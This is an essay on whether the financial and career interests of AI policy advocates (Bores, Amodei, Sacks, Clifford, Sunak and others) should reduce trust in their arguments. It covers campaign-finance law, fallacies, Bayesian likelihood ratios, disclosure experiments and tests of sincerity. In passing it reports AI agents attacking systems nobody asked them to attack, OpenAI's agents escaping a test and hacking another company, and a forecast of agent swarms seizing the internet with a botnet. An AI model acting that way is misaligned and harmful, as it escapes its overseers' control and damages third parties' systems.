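American law treats campaign support as bribery only when an official explicitly promises something in return. The Supreme Court set this rule in *McCormick v. United States* (1991). Robert McCormick, a West Virginia state legislator, had supported a bill to help foreign-trained doctors and took money from their lobbyist during his re-election campaign. The court overturned his extortion conviction because the jury was not required to find an explicit promise.

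The court reasoned that legislators are supposed to help their constituents and that American campaigns are privately funded. If prosecutors could treat a donation followed by a helpful vote as a crime, they could charge almost any member of Congress. The rule protects ordinary politics, but also a legislator who understands what a donor wants and provides it without saying so.

An explicit exchange need not be written down or use particular words, and many courts let juries infer it from what people did. A bargain can also be illegal even if the money goes through a nonprofit. In 2023, a jury convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House. An energy company had sent about $60 million to a nonprofit he controlled while he worked to pass a law rescuing its nuclear plants. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

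A separate rule bans super PACs from coordinating with candidates. On the standard reporting form, a group must swear to the FEC that it did not act "in cooperation, consultation, or concert with" a candidate, or at a candidate's request or suggestion. Coordinated spending counts as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. An individual could give Bores's campaign at most $3,500 for the primary, while a super PAC could spend $15 million on advertisements praising him because its spending was presumed to be independent of his campaign.

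The ban still allows campaigns and outside groups to learn a good deal about what the other wants. A campaign can publish its preferred messages on its website, where a super PAC can read them. FEC rules also let a group ask a candidate about her policy positions before it decides whether to support her. Super PACs may also coordinate with one another (Citizens Union, *Super PACs in the 2025 New York City General Election*, 2025). The hypothetical cases below show how the rules would probably apply to a member of Congress.

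| What happens | Probable result |
|---|---|
| She has supported audits for years, and a super PAC advertises for her | Legal |
| She fills in a group's questionnaire on AI, scores well, and the group spends $2 million to help her | Legal, if nobody promises anything in return or discusses campaign plans |
| She gives the group her unpublished advertising plan, and it buys advertisements to match | Illegal coordination |
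| She tells the group she will add an audit clause to her bill if it spends $2 million | Bribery |

The questionnaire resembles a scorecard planned by Innovation Council Action, a group that David Sacks backs. The group planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Every member can see from a published scorecard what will bring support, so it could change positions without anyone making a deal.

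Leading the Future's statements about Bores concerned who spent money on him and how much, not any promise he made in return. The support they described was legal, but it can still amount to a conflict of interest, because a candidate who hopes for another $15 million has a reason to keep those donors happy. The same is true of the candidates Leading the Future supported.

Super PACs must also report how they spend their money. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, alleged in a May 2026 complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had used shell companies to hide whom they were paying (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)).

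### Who Decides

On September 15, less than three months after he lost, Bores launched a nonprofit called Who Decides with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the 2028 elections, according to Gioino (2026), *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*. Bores wants it to bring together advocacy groups that Democrats already trust and help them agree on some shared aims for AI. It plans to work through existing organisations in 11 battleground states.

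Bores's advocacy thus led to a job running a well-funded institution. His record as the author of the RAISE Act, and the fame that Leading the Future's attacks gave him, probably made it much easier to raise the money. But he could not have predicted those attacks when he wrote the bill, and he spent the following year trying to win a different job. This sequence of events is poor evidence that he supported regulation in order to run a nonprofit.

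The conflict of interest is stronger now. People who give to Who Decides presumably think the public needs more control over AI. If Bores came to believe the dangers were smaller than he had thought, saying so publicly could cost the organisation its income. A lobbyist for AI investors would have the same problem if they became more worried about the dangers.

American nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors publicly, so voters may not learn who gave the first $10 million unless Bores or the donors disclose it. If much of it came from Anthropic's staff or investors, readers would have more reason to check whether the group's proposals favoured that company. Nonprofits must report their leaders' pay in annual tax filings, which should eventually show whether Bores receives a salary.

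### Government staff on outside payrolls

Donors can also support people who work inside government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and some nonprofits, which usually keep paying them. The agency may reimburse the institution. A university can lend the government an AI expert who would not give up her academic job for a temporary post.

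The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examined one such arrangement, using records from a freedom of information request. Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the records, he used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month.

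The suggested link to Anthropic depends on several more steps. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost its whole budget. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

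The Washington Examiner reports no instruction from Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic to anyone in the White House, and it acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. The reimbursements also weaken the claim that a donor was paying for a government official, since taxpayers ultimately paid Buchanan's salary.

The dates make a plan to help Anthropic less likely. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET two years before Anthropic existed. The government announced its main chip controls in October 2022, after Matheny had left the White House and before Anthropic had released a product. Politicians in both parties with no connection to Anthropic supported the controls because they feared China's military use of AI. Even so, Moskovitz had an investment that might benefit from policies his foundation's grantees favoured, and it is reasonable for the public to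 know that.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked for Matheny's comment through the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he now leads, but its article includes no reply from him.

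In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz had more broadly accused AI companies of using staff on such assignments to influence policy "from the inside" and hold back competitors, and he named Moskovitz. Cruz later championed the moratorium on state AI laws, so he too had a policy to defend. Still, the agencies could have answered much of his concern by publishing who employed each person and what they worked on.

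The ethics rules cover only part of this concern. Section 208 applies to specialists on these assignments, so it would have treated Georgetown's financial interests as Buchanan's. It would not have done the same for the interests of a foundation that supported Georgetown, or of a company in which the foundation's main donor had invested. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

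## Whether an advocate's interest is a reason to doubt the argument

People who stand to gain from AI regulation can still be right about the danger, though critics of regulation often treat that gain as an answer to their warnings. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at a radical pace. That may be right about Anthropic's finances, but even if Amodei, the company's chief executive, has a great deal to gain from regulation, that does not make him wrong about the danger.

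Critics use the same argument against legislators and former officials. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. The advocate would gain from regulation.
2. People who would gain from regulation tend to call for it whether or not the public needs it.
3. The advocate's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the public needs it.
4. We should therefore reject what the advocate claims about the risk.

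### From a motive to a conclusion

Whether an advocate gains is a question of fact, and it is often harder to answer than critics assume. Supporting regulation brought Alex Bores millions of dollars' worth of friendly advertising but also millions in attack ads, and he lost.

The second step generalises about people, and the evidence for it is stronger for some kinds of interest than for others. Patent examiners favoured the law firms that later hired them, while most studies of campaign contributions find little effect on votes. "Tend to" could also describe either an advocate who would demand regulation whatever the facts were or one who needs only slightly less evidence than everyone else.

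An advocate's interest can make their word weak evidence for a claim, but weak evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. A roofer who says that a roof leaks will earn money if the owner believes him. She shouldn't simply take his word for it, but she would be foolish to conclude from his interest that the roof is sound. She can check the attic for leaks herself.

An *ad hominem* is an argument directed at a person instead of the person's claim. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on such arguments, did not think they were always fallacies. In one of his examples, Wilma argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated and that action would cost too much, and Bob replies that she is the president of a coal company. Walton thought listeners could reasonably respond to a reply like Bob's by asking whether Wilma had considered the evidence on both sides. The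 reply becomes a fallacy if Bob treats it as a refutation of her claims or as a reason to stop listening.

Many textbooks call Bob's reply a circumstantial ad hominem. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), Walton reserved that term for the charge that someone's conduct contradicts their advice, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to. He classed Bob's reply as an accusation of bias. Amodei has faced both charges. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf wrote that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (the company's first sale of shares to the public). This may be evidence of how seriously Amodei takes his own warning, but the warning could still be correct.

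Karpf did not take the fourth step. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and concluded that the industry should not police itself.

Philosophers also warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The usual example is the ring structure of benzene, which the chemist August Kekulé said came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results. But the philosopher Kevin Klement argued in 2002 that origins matter when a person's belief is itself the evidence. If someone argues that AI must be dangerous because the people who build it are frightened, the argument depends on danger being the best explanation for their fear. A commercial motive is a rival explanation, so it weakens the argument.

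In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe how leading AI companies asked for limits on their own work, and end by suggesting that "maybe we should believe them." It is fair to answer that suggestion by pointing to the companies' interests.

### Testimony and evidence that others can check

An advocate's interest matters most when listeners have to take the advocate's word for something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. No outsider could check that forecast when he made it. A reader who accepts it relies partly on his judgment, so his position at Anthropic is relevant.

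The same essay describes an incident in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The evaluation organisation METR published an investigation of the incident, so readers can examine what happened without having to trust Amodei's account.

Outside checks can limit a claim as well as confirm it. Anthropic had an obvious reason to make its unreleased models look powerful when it announced in November 2026 that they had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the result alarmed cryptographers so much that they formed an emergency review group. Experts also noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power.

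Readers can judge some arguments with hardly any trust in the advocate. A legislator might say that developers should not choose their own auditors, because an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Anyone can assess that argument without knowing who funds her campaign.

Data need more care, because an interested person can choose what to publish. A developer could run 20 tests on a model and report only the three with the most alarming results, while an opponent of regulation could report only the three most reassuring. Either selection would mislead, even if every reported result were accurate. Walton's question about whether someone has considered both sides is useful because it prompts readers to ask for the other 17 tests.

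### How much to discount an interested advocate

Probability can show how much an interest weakens someone's testimony. Suppose a reader thinks a risk is equally likely to be serious or not, and then hears an advocate call for regulation. She needs to know how often such an advocate would speak up if the risk were serious, and how often if it were not. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying her starting odds of one to one by that ratio gives her new odds.

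| The advocate | Speaks up if the risk is serious | Speaks up if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her belief that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no interest either way | 60% | 20% | 3 | Rises from 50% to 75% |
| Would gain from regulation | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | Rises from 50% to 57% |
| Would lose from regulation | 30% | 5% | 6 | Rises from 50% to 86% |

If 50 of 100 cases are serious, and the advocate who would gain speaks up in 40 of those and 30 of the others, then 40 of his 70 warnings, or 57%, are right.

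His warning is much weaker evidence than a disinterested one, but it still raises her belief that the risk is serious. It would have no effect if he spoke up equally often whether or not the risk was serious. It would lower her belief only if he spoke up more often when the risk was not serious, and wanting regulation gives him no reason to do that. The argument from motive therefore fails at its fourth step. At most, it gives her a reason to ignore his warning and go back to 50%.

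She would learn more from his silence, because he has so much to gain by speaking. He stays quiet 20% of the time if the risk is serious and 40% of the time if it is not, so his silence would lower her belief that the risk is serious to 33%.

Agreement among interested advocates is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. VandeHei and Allen describe leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supporting limits or regulation within a few days of each other. If four advocates like the one in the second row reached their views independently, her belief would rise to 76%. If all four spoke because the same law would help them, the last three would add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

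The same reasoning applies to opponents of regulation. An investor who would save money without AI laws might call the risk small 80% of the time if it is small, and 60% of the time if it is serious. If the reader heard only him call the risk small, her belief that it is serious would fall from 50% to 43%. If she also heard the advocate who would gain from regulation call it serious, the two claims would cancel out and her belief would stay at 50%.

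These differences matter much less once she has evidence she can check. Suppose the advocate also publishes a test that anyone can repeat, and a dangerous result is nine times as likely if the risk is serious as if it is not. Other researchers repeat the test and get that result. Her belief that the risk is serious rises to 92% if the advocate had an interest, and to 96% if he had none. The gap between the two cases shrinks from 18 percentage points to four.

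Deciding which row an advocate belongs in is harder. A law that delayed Anthropic's models would cost the company revenue, while one that held back its rivals could help it, and a single law could do both. A reader should be at 57% if she places Amodei in the second row and at 86% if she places him in the third. Tests of sincerity, such as whether he has already accepted a loss, could help her choose.

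### What happens when advisers disclose an interest

The calculation assumes that people adjust by the right amount once they know about an interest. Governments rely on them to do so. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies involve disclosure. Disclosure is also the main safeguard for members of Congress. But experiments suggest that listeners adjust too little and that disclosure can make advisers more biased.

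In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated how much money was in jars of coins with help from an adviser. Advisers could examine the jars up close, while estimators saw them from a distance for only ten seconds, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper. The researchers paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers more when their estimator was accurate, and others more when their estimator's figure was high. Only some estimators learned that their adviser wanted a high figure. The amounts in the table are rounded averages.

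| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4. Estimators who were warned discounted the advice by only about $3 more than those who were not, so the warned group still gave higher answers.

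Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Some may have felt freer to exaggerate because the listener had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Others may have raised their figures to offset the discount they expected listeners to apply. AcaWiki gives a different explanation, that people trust an adviser more for being open, but this fits poorly with the finding that listeners discounted the advice more.

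People discount too little partly because they find it hard to forget a number. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses moved towards the resulting number, although it was obviously irrelevant. A reader who hears a conflicted chief executive put the chance of catastrophe at 20% might lower it to 15%, but she would still be starting from his number.

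Later work supports parts of this account. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both explanations for the advisers' behaviour and found that listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe other experiments in which disclosure pressured people to follow advice they distrusted, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could refuse in private. A legislator who meets a lobbyist face to face probably feels more of this pressure than someone reading an op-ed.

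Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect and listeners got feedback (Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt), when listeners could punish bad advice (Bryan Church and Xi Kuang), and when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first (Sunita Sah). Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying, whereas in ordinary life a biased adviser often believes the advice, and nobody can prove otherwise. Church and Kuang acknowledged this limit in their own study. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and advisers with reputations to protect, but concluded that mandatory disclosure could make matters worse and might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

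Cain's article with Banker declares no conflicts of interest, but he was defending his own findings, so he had a secondary interest in being right. Readers can still check his criticisms against the designs of the other experiments.

It is uncertain how well the coin-jar experiments apply to AI policy. Advocates of regulation face hostile journalists and opponents, so the public usually hears the other side, which might help people discount the advocates' claims by the right amount. However, the opponents often have conflicts of interest too, and claims about AI policy are harder to check than the value of a jar of coins, which researchers can count. The experiments are a reason to want more than disclosure, such as an independent assessment that legislators can read alongside a developer's own.

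### Bootleggers and Baptists

A law often has both sincere and self-interested supporters. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle called such an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists," after the supporters of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted to be rid of their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason for a law that also helped the bootleggers.

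Bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales, but that does not show whether the bans were a good idea. In 1986, DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It was developing substitutes, so it stood to gain from limits, but the damage to the ozone layer was real.

Self-interest can still affect how a law works. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler studied American rules that in effect made new coal power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Some stations could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmentalists supported the scrubbers, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the East, who would have lost customers without them. The coal producers' interest was a good reason to check whether the law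 had to require scrubbers, even though the pollution was a good reason to have a law.

An advocate can have both safety and commercial motives. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes Amodei is calling for slower AI development out of concern about safety. He also argues that a slower pace would ease commercial problems that rapid progress has created for the leading developers. Thompson rejects Amodei's view of the danger, so he had no obvious reason to describe Amodei's concern as sincere.

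### The capture charge against Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a possible law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block a model's training or release.

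David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and, according to VandeHei and Allen, argued that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar, earlier claim by Sacks that Anthropic was using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated." If that were true, it would weaken Coxon's warning as testimony but would not change what audits cost start-ups.

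The argument about fixed costs is stronger because others can check the arithmetic, which does not depend on Sacks's own investments in technology firms. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on it. Anthropic, which Kahn reported was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, would spend less than 0.02%.

The argument depends on which companies the law would cover. In August, Amodei replied to the earlier charge by saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. The November plan also concentrates on frontier models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter. A small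 model that sorts a hospital's appointments would presumably be exempt, which would answer much of Sacks's objection. But Amodei published principles, not a bill with exact thresholds. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and modify. If Congress extended the same duties to those models, the objection would be much stronger.

Two other parts of the plan fit the charge poorly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. A developer that wanted a law for its own protection would normally ask for a single national standard and a shield against lawsuits.

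The plan could still help Anthropic without hurting small companies. A compulsory wait might preserve the leading developer's advantage or let its rivals catch up, depending on which models the wait covered. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Parekh also cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November plan. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to harm the company much, although Anthropic announced its encryption result the same day, which could also have raised the share price.

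Whether a law amounts to regulatory capture depends on what it does, and Congress had not yet written this one. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supported regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Legislators who share that view could keep Amodei's audits, exempt small companies, and charge the rest for the audits in proportion to their revenue.

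## Tests for separating safety concern from self-interest

Six tests give readers some evidence of what an advocate would have said if they had nothing to gain, which nobody can observe directly. Each test compares what the advocate said or did with what a purely self-interested person would probably have said or done. The tests work the same way for people who oppose AI regulation.

### Whether the position came before the interest

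As with campaign money, a later job cannot have created a view that the advocate already held. If the view changed only after the interest appeared, the interest is a plausible cause, although an accident or new research might also explain the change.

Before the midterm elections, David Sacks said that "there is an incentive for political actors to try and amplify the fear" (Kaloi 2026, *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*). If the elections explained the warnings about AI, politicians who had rarely mentioned the subject should have taken it up shortly before the vote and dropped it soon afterwards. Alex Bores's RAISE Act passed New York's legislature 17 months before the midterms. Several Democratic senators were still competing to lead on AI safety after the midterms, though by then their party's leadership contest gave them a new reason to do so.

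Timing can mislead in both directions. A minister who called for audits in 2023 and joined an auditing firm in 2026 might lose confidence in audits a year later and keep quiet to protect her salary. She might also have supported audits in 2023 because she expected the auditing business to grow. Some people have had an interest for so long that there is no earlier period to examine. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, dates from 2017 (Hashim, 2026, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*), years before any state passed a law on frontier AI.

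### Whether the position cost the advocate something

People seldom accept a large loss for a view they do not hold, so accepting one is evidence of sincerity. That evidence is strongest when the advocate expected the loss and kept the position anyway. A position that brings only rewards is weaker evidence of self-interest, because sincere advocates also attract supporters who agree with them.

The value of the assets someone sells can overstate what they gave up. Fortune (2025), citing a government memo, reported that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings after Sacks's appointment, at least $85 million of it his own. But an investor who sells $85 million of assets at the market price receives $85 million in cash. He loses the tax he pays and any later rise in the assets' value, and he avoids a loss if their value falls. Sacks may still be right that the job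 cost him money.

Those sales were also a condition of working in the White House. An adviser with the same assets who wanted strict AI laws would have faced the same pressure to sell, so the sales are weak evidence of why Sacks opposed such laws.

### Who gains from the proposal

One test is whether a proposal gives power or money to the advocate's employer, donors or institution. If it does, sincere and self-interested advocates both have reason to support it. If it burdens those parties, self-interest is a less likely explanation for the advocate's support.

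The details of a proposal are usually better evidence of motive than its general aim. Suppose a former minister sits on the board of an auditing firm and argues for compulsory audits. Either government staff or private firms could do the audits. If she insists on private firms, she should be able to explain why they would do the work better. If she would accept either, the firm's income is less likely to explain her support.

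A rule that burdens the advocate's own side may still serve their interests if it burdens competitors more. Advocates may also support a rule that benefits their own side for reasons other than self-interest, since people may favour an institution simply because they know it best.

### Whether the position is the same in private

If an advocate warns about catastrophe on television but privately asks legislators to drop an audit clause, readers have good reason to doubt the warning. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that many companies and other industry groups that support AI regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. This finding is based on press reports and describes organisations, not individual former officials.

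Consistency is only modest evidence of independence, because a paid advocate can also be consistent. Kyrsten Sinema supported the Chandler data centre in her emails to council members and at public meetings while working for the company that wanted to build it.

A difference between public and private statements can also be innocent. A legislator may campaign for fines of $10 million and privately accept $1 million because she needs the governor's signature. Leaked messages are also a poor sample of what an advocate says in private, because the leaker may choose the most embarrassing ones.

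### Whether similar people without the interest agree

One test is to compare a legislator who could gain from an AI law with colleagues who could not, but who belong to the same party and have similar expertise and voters. If those colleagues also support the law, self-interest is not needed to explain her support. If only she supports it, and only she has an offer from a company that would benefit, the offer becomes a more likely explanation.

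Comparing an advocate with similar people who lack the interest depends on choosing those people before looking at their opinions. Otherwise, the advocate's critics and defenders can each pick people who support their case. People who seem to be outsiders may have an undisclosed interest or may have learned their view from the advocate. Even real agreement shows only that someone could reach the position without the interest, not that the advocate did.

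### Whether the advocate accepts safeguards

A safeguard can separate a policy from its sponsor's personal gain. The sponsor of a bill that creates an AI agency could promise not to work there for five years, or add a clause that bars every legislator who voted on the bill from working there. If she mainly wants the agency to exist, she loses little by accepting such a limit. If she refuses, she may want the job, but she may also believe she would do it well.

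Some safeguards require no sacrifice, such as ruling out a post that nobody would have offered. Others protect against a different danger. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reports that ARIA buys Anthropic's technology under a commercial licence. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled those dealings behind an "ethical wall", with outside lawyers, and that Clifford was not involved. That arrangement could protect ARIA's contracts from favouritism, but it did not apply to what he said about AI laws.

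### Six people compared

The table applies the tests to one position and one main interest for each person:

- **Rishi Sunak and Matt Clifford** supported government testing of the most capable models, and both later took jobs at Anthropic.
- **Alex Bores** wanted binding rules for frontier developers, and groups that favour regulation spent heavily on his campaign.
- **Cédric O** objected in 2023 to European rules for powerful models while he owned shares in Mistral.
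- **Dean Ball** wants regulation to stay narrow, and works for OpenAI.
- **David Sacks** wants one federal framework to replace state laws, and has investments in technology companies.

A result is "supporting" if it makes it less likely that the interest shaped the position, "opposing" if it makes this more likely, and "unknown" if the public evidence is missing or points both ways.

| Test | Sunak | Clifford | Bores | O | Ball | Sacks |
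|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position came before the interest | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting | Opposing | Supporting | Unknown |
| Position cost the advocate something | Unknown | Unknown | Supporting | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Proposal does not favour the advocate's side | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Opposing | Opposing | Opposing |
| Same position in private | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
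| Similar people without the interest agree | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting | Unknown | Unknown | Supporting |
| Accepts safeguards | Supporting | Supporting | Unknown | Unknown | Supporting | Unknown |

Clifford's early concern about AI safety is well documented. The Next Web credits him with building much of the 2023 safety summit and the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. People with no job at Anthropic shared his concern, including Dame Chi Onwurah. In a letter published by the House of Commons, she objected to his keeping both posts and also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company.

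Sacks also has allies who don't share his investments. Jared Polis, Colorado's governor, supported a pause on state AI laws even though it could reduce his own office's authority. Steve Bannon, a former senior White House official, strongly disagreed with Sacks, but everyone in the table has some critics with backgrounds similar to their own.

The proposals of O, Ball and Sacks would each spare their companies or investments some regulation. It is less clear whether the others' proposals serve their interests. Government testing could hurt Anthropic by slowing its releases or help it by reassuring its customers. The RAISE Act gave Bores no money or post. However, Anthropic is the largest known funder of the groups that supported him, and it might find the act easier to comply with than its rivals would.

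The row on private statements is empty because outsiders have seen almost nothing that these six people said privately about regulation. Kaloi cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials "privately researched" whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. That suggests his colleagues were concerned but doesn't show what he told them.

Adding up the entries would not give a valid ranking of the six people, because the tests overlap, some are much stronger than others, and many of the unknowns only reflect which records are public. The table concerns the origins of particular positions, not whether those positions are right or the people are honest.

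### The two hardest entries

The timing of Cédric O's objections is difficult to classify. He called for more regulation as a minister and objected to the rules for powerful models once he owned shares in Mistral, which counts against him. But if negotiators added those rules only after he left office, as he says, he could hardly have objected to them as a minister.

The entry is "opposing" because his public emphasis moved toward his new interest, but it is the weakest of the four opposing entries. If one of the quotations he has offered to the Assemblée nationale predates Mistral and opposes rules that apply to powerful models regardless of their use, the entry should change to "supporting." If he had welcomed such rules as a minister, the case for influence would be much stronger.

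It is hard to tell whether Alex Bores's support for AI regulation hurt him overall. He lost his election after heavy spending against him, but groups on his side spent far more, and he now runs a well-funded nonprofit. Going by the totals alone, he may have gained more than he lost by supporting regulation.

The order of events favours him. He learned that he was a super PAC's main target before Public First's network had spent anything to help him, and he kept campaigning on AI regulation, although he and his co-sponsor did accept much lower fines in the act. Still, he might have guessed that attacks by AI investors would make him popular with Manhattan Democrats. The entry is "supporting" because of the risk he took, but the money he attracted later makes it less convincing than his defeat alone would suggest.

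### A study that could measure the effect

Individual cases cannot show how often the prospect of a job changes what officials say. Researchers could investigate this by matching each official who later joined an AI company with one who did not, but who belonged to the same party and had a similar post and record on technology. Coders who did not know which officials had joined AI companies would then score each person's votes and public statements on AI regulation.

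The researchers could compare the two groups before and after job talks began, using a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change among the peers from the change among the officials who moved. In this invented example, the percentages are the share of votes and statements that supported binding rules for developers:

| Group | Before job talks | After job talks began | Change |
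|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who later joined AI companies | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Matched peers | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| Difference between the groups | 5 points | −5 points | −10 points |

The peers' support fell by 5 points without any job talks, perhaps because their party's leaders changed course. The officials who moved would probably have shifted by about the same amount without the talks, so the estimated effect of the talks is −15 − (−5) = −10 points. Using only the movers' own change of −15 points would exaggerate the effect, because it includes that shift. Comparing the two groups only in the later period gives −5 points, which understates the effect because the movers started out more favourable to regulation than their peers.

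The calculation relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the talks. Nobody can prove this, but researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If the officials who moved had already been losing interest in regulation faster than their peers, the 10-point estimate would be unreliable.

A fair study would also include officials who joined auditing firms or safety charities, since their support for regulation might rise while they were negotiating those jobs. It should report results separately for each kind of employer. If one kind of job prospect raised support by 10 points and another lowered it by 10, the average effect across two equal groups would be zero, hiding both effects.

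### Hidden dates, small samples and selection

The researchers would need to know when job talks began, which is usually secret. Suppose support falls by 10 points as soon as talks begin, but the researchers date the start six months too late. If they compare the year before that date with the year after, support will already have fallen for half of the "before" year, so they will measure a drop of only 5 points.

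House members report job negotiations to their ethics committee in confidence, so better dates for those negotiations already exist for some members. Congress could let researchers use the records after a few years, but they would not cover the period when an official only hoped for an offer.

Few legislators have joined AI companies, so chance could seriously distort the results. If the typical official's support varies by about 25 points between the two periods for unrelated reasons, a comparison with 20 people in each group would have a margin of error of more than 15 points either way. An estimated effect of −10 points would then be too uncertain to rely on, since the true effect could easily be zero. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 7 points.

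The Revolving Door Project lists more than 100 former Biden officials at AI companies, but that may not be enough for a test. Many of them probably said little in public about AI regulation, and those who commented usually spoke for the administration. Legislators' votes are better evidence of their own positions, but there are fewer legislators to study.

Selection is the hardest obstacle. Difference-in-differences can account for companies hiring people who were always more sceptical of regulation, because it measures changes from each group's starting point. But it does not account for people whose views were already changing. For example, an official might become convinced that AI laws do more harm than good, say so in speeches, and only then, as a result, start looking for a job in the industry. An analyst could wrongly conclude from the data that the job talks had changed her mind.

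A partial solution is to look for job opportunities that arise for reasons unrelated to officials' views. For example, a developer might open an office in one state and hire people with government experience there. Researchers could then compare the advocacy of officials in that state with that of similar officials elsewhere, including those who never took a job.

### Two studies of capture in AI policy

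Nobody appears to have done such a study for AI. The closest research concerns regulatory capture.

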